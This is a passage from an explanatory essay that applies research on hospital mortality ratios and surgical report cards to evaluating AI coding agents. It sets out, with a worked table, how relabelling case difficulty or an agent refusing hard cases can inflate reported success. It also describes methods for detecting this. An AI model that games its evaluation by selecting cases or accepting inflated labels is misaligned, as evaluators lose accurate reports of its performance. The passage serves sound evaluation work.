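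Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, made a similar objection on behalf of the Dr Foster Unit, the research group that developed the ratios. They accepted that poor coding affects the ratios but called the invented example extreme and said that the size of the effect is what matters. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, reported that an earlier analysis had found that leaving out patients' other illnesses changed the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals). So poor coding does affect the ratios, but it probably doesn't explain most of the variation between English hospitals.

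### Stable deaths and a rising ratio in Shropshire

*A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examined a trust in Shropshire whose ratio rose from 99 in 2008/09 to 118 in 2009/10, making it a high-mortality trust. Mohammed and Stevens plotted observed and expected deaths separately for each month over three years, using records of 74,860 admissions to the trust's two hospitals.

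Observed deaths were fairly stable, but expected deaths had fallen. If observed deaths had not changed at all, the rise in the ratio from 99 to 118 would mean that expected deaths fell by about 16%. The ratio rose most, from 105 to 130, at the Princess Royal Hospital, where expected deaths were below their average for ten months in a row.

Staff at the Princess Royal were recording fewer diagnoses per patient than before, which lowered the patients' Charlson scores and therefore the number of expected deaths. The patients were probably not less ill, since their average age and the share of emergencies had barely changed, and the average stay there was getting longer. Mohammed and Stevens conclude that poorer recording explains some of the rise, though they can't say how much. The trust's own review of case notes found no significant concerns about care.

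This explanation fits the trust's other hospital less well. Its ratio rose from 95 to 110 and its expected deaths also fell, although staff there were recording more diagnoses, which should have raised expected deaths.

Another possible cause is the yearly update of the model. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) explains that the model compares each hospital with the national average for the same year. When death rates fall nationally, expected deaths fall even at a hospital whose patients and records stay the same. Figures from Jacques and colleagues show that the national death rate fell by about 6% that year, so this could account for part of the 16%. An agent measured against the current average of its competitors could likewise seem to get worse when its own performance has not changed.

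Jacques and colleagues avoided that problem by fitting one model to all admissions in England from 2005 to 2010. The national ratio fell by 24%. The model's most doubtful variable was patients' other illnesses. The share of patients with a recorded second illness rose from 26% to 35%, probably because hospitals were keeping fuller records. Without that variable, the ratio still fell by 18%. Jacques and colleagues suggest that both better care and a healthier population contributed to the fall.

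### Poor care at Mid Staffordshire

Blaming a bad ratio on record-keeping can be just as wrong. In 2007, the Mid Staffordshire trust learned that its ratio for 2005/06 was 127. The trust put much of its effort into checking whether poor recording was the cause. The national regulator then investigated its emergency care and found poor standards that had led to unnecessary deaths.

Of the four hospitals that Mohammed and colleagues studied, Mid Staffordshire had the largest discrepancy in their tests. In 2006/07, emergency admission raised the odds of death there about 4.6 times as much as the national model allowed. The researchers recognise that either poor care or a misleading label can cause such a discrepancy, and that no statistical test can separate the two. Given what the regulator found, poor care may well have caused some of the discrepancy at Mid Staffordshire.

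The trust's ratio later fell from a peak of 138. Bottle and colleagues show that it fell at first because expected deaths grew faster than actual deaths. The raw death rate rose slightly between late 2005 and early 2008. The average score for other illnesses rose from 2.8 in 2006/07 to 4.7 in 2008/09, which they attribute mainly to changes in recording. Deaths fell sharply only after the investigation began in 2008, and Bottle and colleagues doubt that better care alone could explain such a large and sudden drop.

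Bottle and colleagues defend the ratios as a cheap way to find hospitals that need a closer look, alongside other measures. Their research group received most of its funding from the company that publishes the ratios. But Mid Staffordshire supports their argument, because its high ratio helped prompt the investigation that found the poor care.

### Relabelling cases

None of this shows that anyone changed records to improve a score. At Shropshire, the change made the trust look worse. But a developer who wanted to show progress on hard cases could do it by changing only the labels. The table uses the month-1 results, and the agent solves the same 670 cases in every row.

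| Labels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450 of 500 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| 100 easy cases relabelled hard | 360 of 400 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 130 of 300 (43%) |
| 50 medium cases relabelled hard | 450 of 500 (90%) | 160 of 250 (64%) | 60 of 250 (24%) |

Relabelling 100 typical easy cases as hard more than doubles the success rate on hard cases and leaves the other rates unchanged. It also raises the expected number of failures from 330 to 400, so the O/E ratio improves from 1.00 to about 0.83.

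The relabelling in the last row would be harder to detect. The 50 relabelled cases are among the more difficult medium ones, and the agent solves 20 of them. This 40% success rate is below the average for medium cases but above the average for hard ones, so moving the cases from medium to hard raises both averages. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. Someone could defend each of the 50 changes individually, and the resulting figures would look like a modest, believable improvement.

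### Surgical report cards

A provider can also improve its score by choosing its cases. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for patients' risk, but surgeons could often see signs of illness that the adjustment missed.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effect of these report cards using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, both for bypass patients and for everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can decline to operate, but hospitals usually admit heart attack patients even if they would prefer not to. The researchers could therefore use the heart attack group to track people who might have had surgery, whether or not they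 did.

Hospital spending on bypass patients in the year before surgery is a rough measure of how ill they were. Between 1990 and 1994, the average fell by 7.0% in New York and Pennsylvania and by 1.6% in three neighbouring states, and was almost unchanged across all other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts everywhere. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania therefore seem to have shifted towards operating on healthier patients.

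The report cards also seem to have improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike, and teaching hospitals treated more of the severely ill. This could have helped patients if teaching hospitals were better at treating them.

Heart attack patients as a whole did not do better, although deaths within a year among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, which on its own would suggest better surgery. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse, with readmissions for heart failure rising by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

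Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) credited New York's report card with large improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced the fall in deaths among bypass patients but attributed it to selection. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had begun to accept only healthier patients for bypass surgery, but other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions. Better surgery and more selective admission could both have contributed to the fall in deaths.

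The evidence for selection is good but not conclusive. Spending in the previous year is a crude measure of illness, since about 70% of heart attack patients had no such spending. Only two states introduced these report cards, so other changes there at the same time could have affected the results.

Reporting results for everyone with an illness, whatever treatment they receive, may reduce the incentive to select patients. California and Wisconsin published death rates this way, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that patient selection changed there. But those report cards used less detailed medical data, and doctors may have given them less attention.

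### How well mortality ratios track avoidable deaths

A well-adjusted mortality ratio can still be a poor measure of care if most of the deaths it counts were unavoidable. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, had experienced doctors review 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 English trusts. The doctors judged 3.6% of the deaths probably avoidable. A trust with a ratio ten points higher had a share of avoidable deaths only 0.3 percentage points higher (interval −0.2 to 0.7).

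If every extra death behind a rise from 105 to 115 had been avoidable, the avoidable share would have risen by about eight percentage points. Even at the upper limit of 0.7 percentage points, only about one in eight of those deaths would have been avoidable. The study can't rule out a weaker relationship that would still matter, since 0.7 points is a fifth of the average avoidable share.

The doctors' judgements were also uncertain. When two of them reviewed the same death, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The avoidable share fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13, but Hogan and colleagues don't treat this as proof of better care. The wording of the question had changed, patients seemed sicker, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues.

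*What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* (Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford, 2007) reviewed 36 studies that compared adjusted death rates with the quality of care. Of the 51 relationships identified, 26 linked better care to lower mortality, 16 showed no link and nine linked better care to higher mortality. The expected link was almost three times as common as the reverse, so adjusted death rates probably carry some information about care, but they are too unreliable to judge a single hospital.

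### Which lessons apply to agents

A company that builds an agent and controls its difficulty labels supplies both the results and the information used to adjust them, like a hospital that records its own patients' illnesses. The company may choose the strata after seeing the results, or its model may rate the complexity of its own sessions, as in Anthropic's data on Claude Code. Even if everyone acts in good faith, replacing the model that does the rating could change the labels.

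The report cards are relevant to an agent that can refuse cases or a router that can divert them, especially if the agent or router uses signs of difficulty that the evaluator does not record. They have little relevance to a fixed benchmark on which every agent must attempt every task. The better matching is also relevant, because sending hard cases to the strongest agent can help customers even as it lowers that agent's average. This is another reason to follow every arriving case to its outcome.

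The comparison with avoidable deaths is weaker, because a hospital can give excellent care to a patient who dies, whereas an unsolved case is usually the agent's failure. The comparison fits best where many tasks are impossible or have broken tests, because we can learn nothing about the agent from most failures there.

### Checking the labels

People or models that label cases should be blind to the agent's version as well as the outcome. Pitches and colleagues warn that reviewers who know a hospital has a high death rate may examine its care more critically. But blinding is hard to guarantee. Hogan's reviewers were not given the trusts' ratios but could easily have looked them up. Similarly, someone who reads an agent's transcript may recognise the version from its style.

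If the labels already exist, one rater can check whether the labelling has changed by relabelling a random sample from both periods, in mixed order. Suppose the rater checks 100 "hard" cases from each month and agrees with 90 of the labels in month 1 but only 60 in month 2, judging the rest to be medium. An unchanged agent that solves 20% of hard cases and 60% of medium ones would appear to improve from 24% to 36% on "hard" cases. Allowing for sampling error, the change in labelling would account for a rise of roughly 7.5 to 16.5 points.

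The sample should also include cases labelled easy and medium, because hard cases may have moved into those groups. A rater who is too strict does little harm if they are equally strict for both months. But relabelling can't recover information that the records never contained.

Plotting observed and expected failures separately, as Mohammed and Stevens did with deaths, shows which changed. In the original two-month example, observed failures fell from 330 to 219 and expected failures fell from 330 to 222, which suggests an easier workload. If someone relabels 100 easy cases as hard, observed failures stay at 330 and expected failures rise to 400.

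A better agent with a harder workload could produce the same plot as relabelling. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs measures that don't depend on anyone's judgement. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* proposes such measures for hospitals. One unconscious stroke patient may be diagnosed with stroke and another with fainting, but their blood test results don't depend on the diagnosis. For a coding agent, the evaluator could use the size of the repository and the length of the request. If these stay the same while the share of "hard" cases rises, the labels need checking.

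### How much hidden difficulty would cancel a gain

A sensitivity analysis calculates how large an unrecorded difference between the cases would have to be to explain a claimed improvement. In the simplest version, the cases are of two kinds, and nobody has recorded which is which:

Shift needed = claimed gain ÷ gap in success rate between the two kinds

The shift is the change in the share of cases of the easier kind, and the formula assumes the gap is the same in both periods. Suppose a developer reports that success on hard cases rose from 20% to 28%, with 800 different cases in each period. The 95% interval for the gain is 3.8 to 12.2 percentage points.

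| Gap between the two kinds | Shift that explains the whole gain | Shift that brings the lower limit to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 points | 19 points |
| 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 60 points | 13 points | 6 points |

The middle row matches the earlier example, in which the agent solved 50% of cases where the user named the faulty file and 10% of the others. A 20-point increase in the share of users who named the file would explain the entire gain. A 10-point increase would make the remaining gain statistically insignificant.

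The evaluator then has to judge whether such a shift is plausible, using recorded changes as a rough guide. Bug-fixing's share of Claude Code sessions fell by 14 points in about half a year, so a hidden shift of 10 points over a similar period is plausible, and the 8-point gain would be weak evidence that the agent had improved. The same shift within a week would be more surprising, unless the developer had started serving different customers or changed its request form.

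Real workloads may differ in several hidden ways at once, and simulation can handle these differences more easily than a formula. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) investigated when poor adjustment would make a treatment look useless or harmful. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, they simulated studies of treatments that doctors give to sicker patients.

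Larger gains are much harder to explain by a change in case mix. Even if Claude solved one kind of open-ended task 80 percentage points more often than another, the share of the easier kind would have to grow by about 63 points to produce the 50-point rise that Anthropic reported. But this calculation covers only differences between the cases, so it doesn't rule out a more lenient judge.
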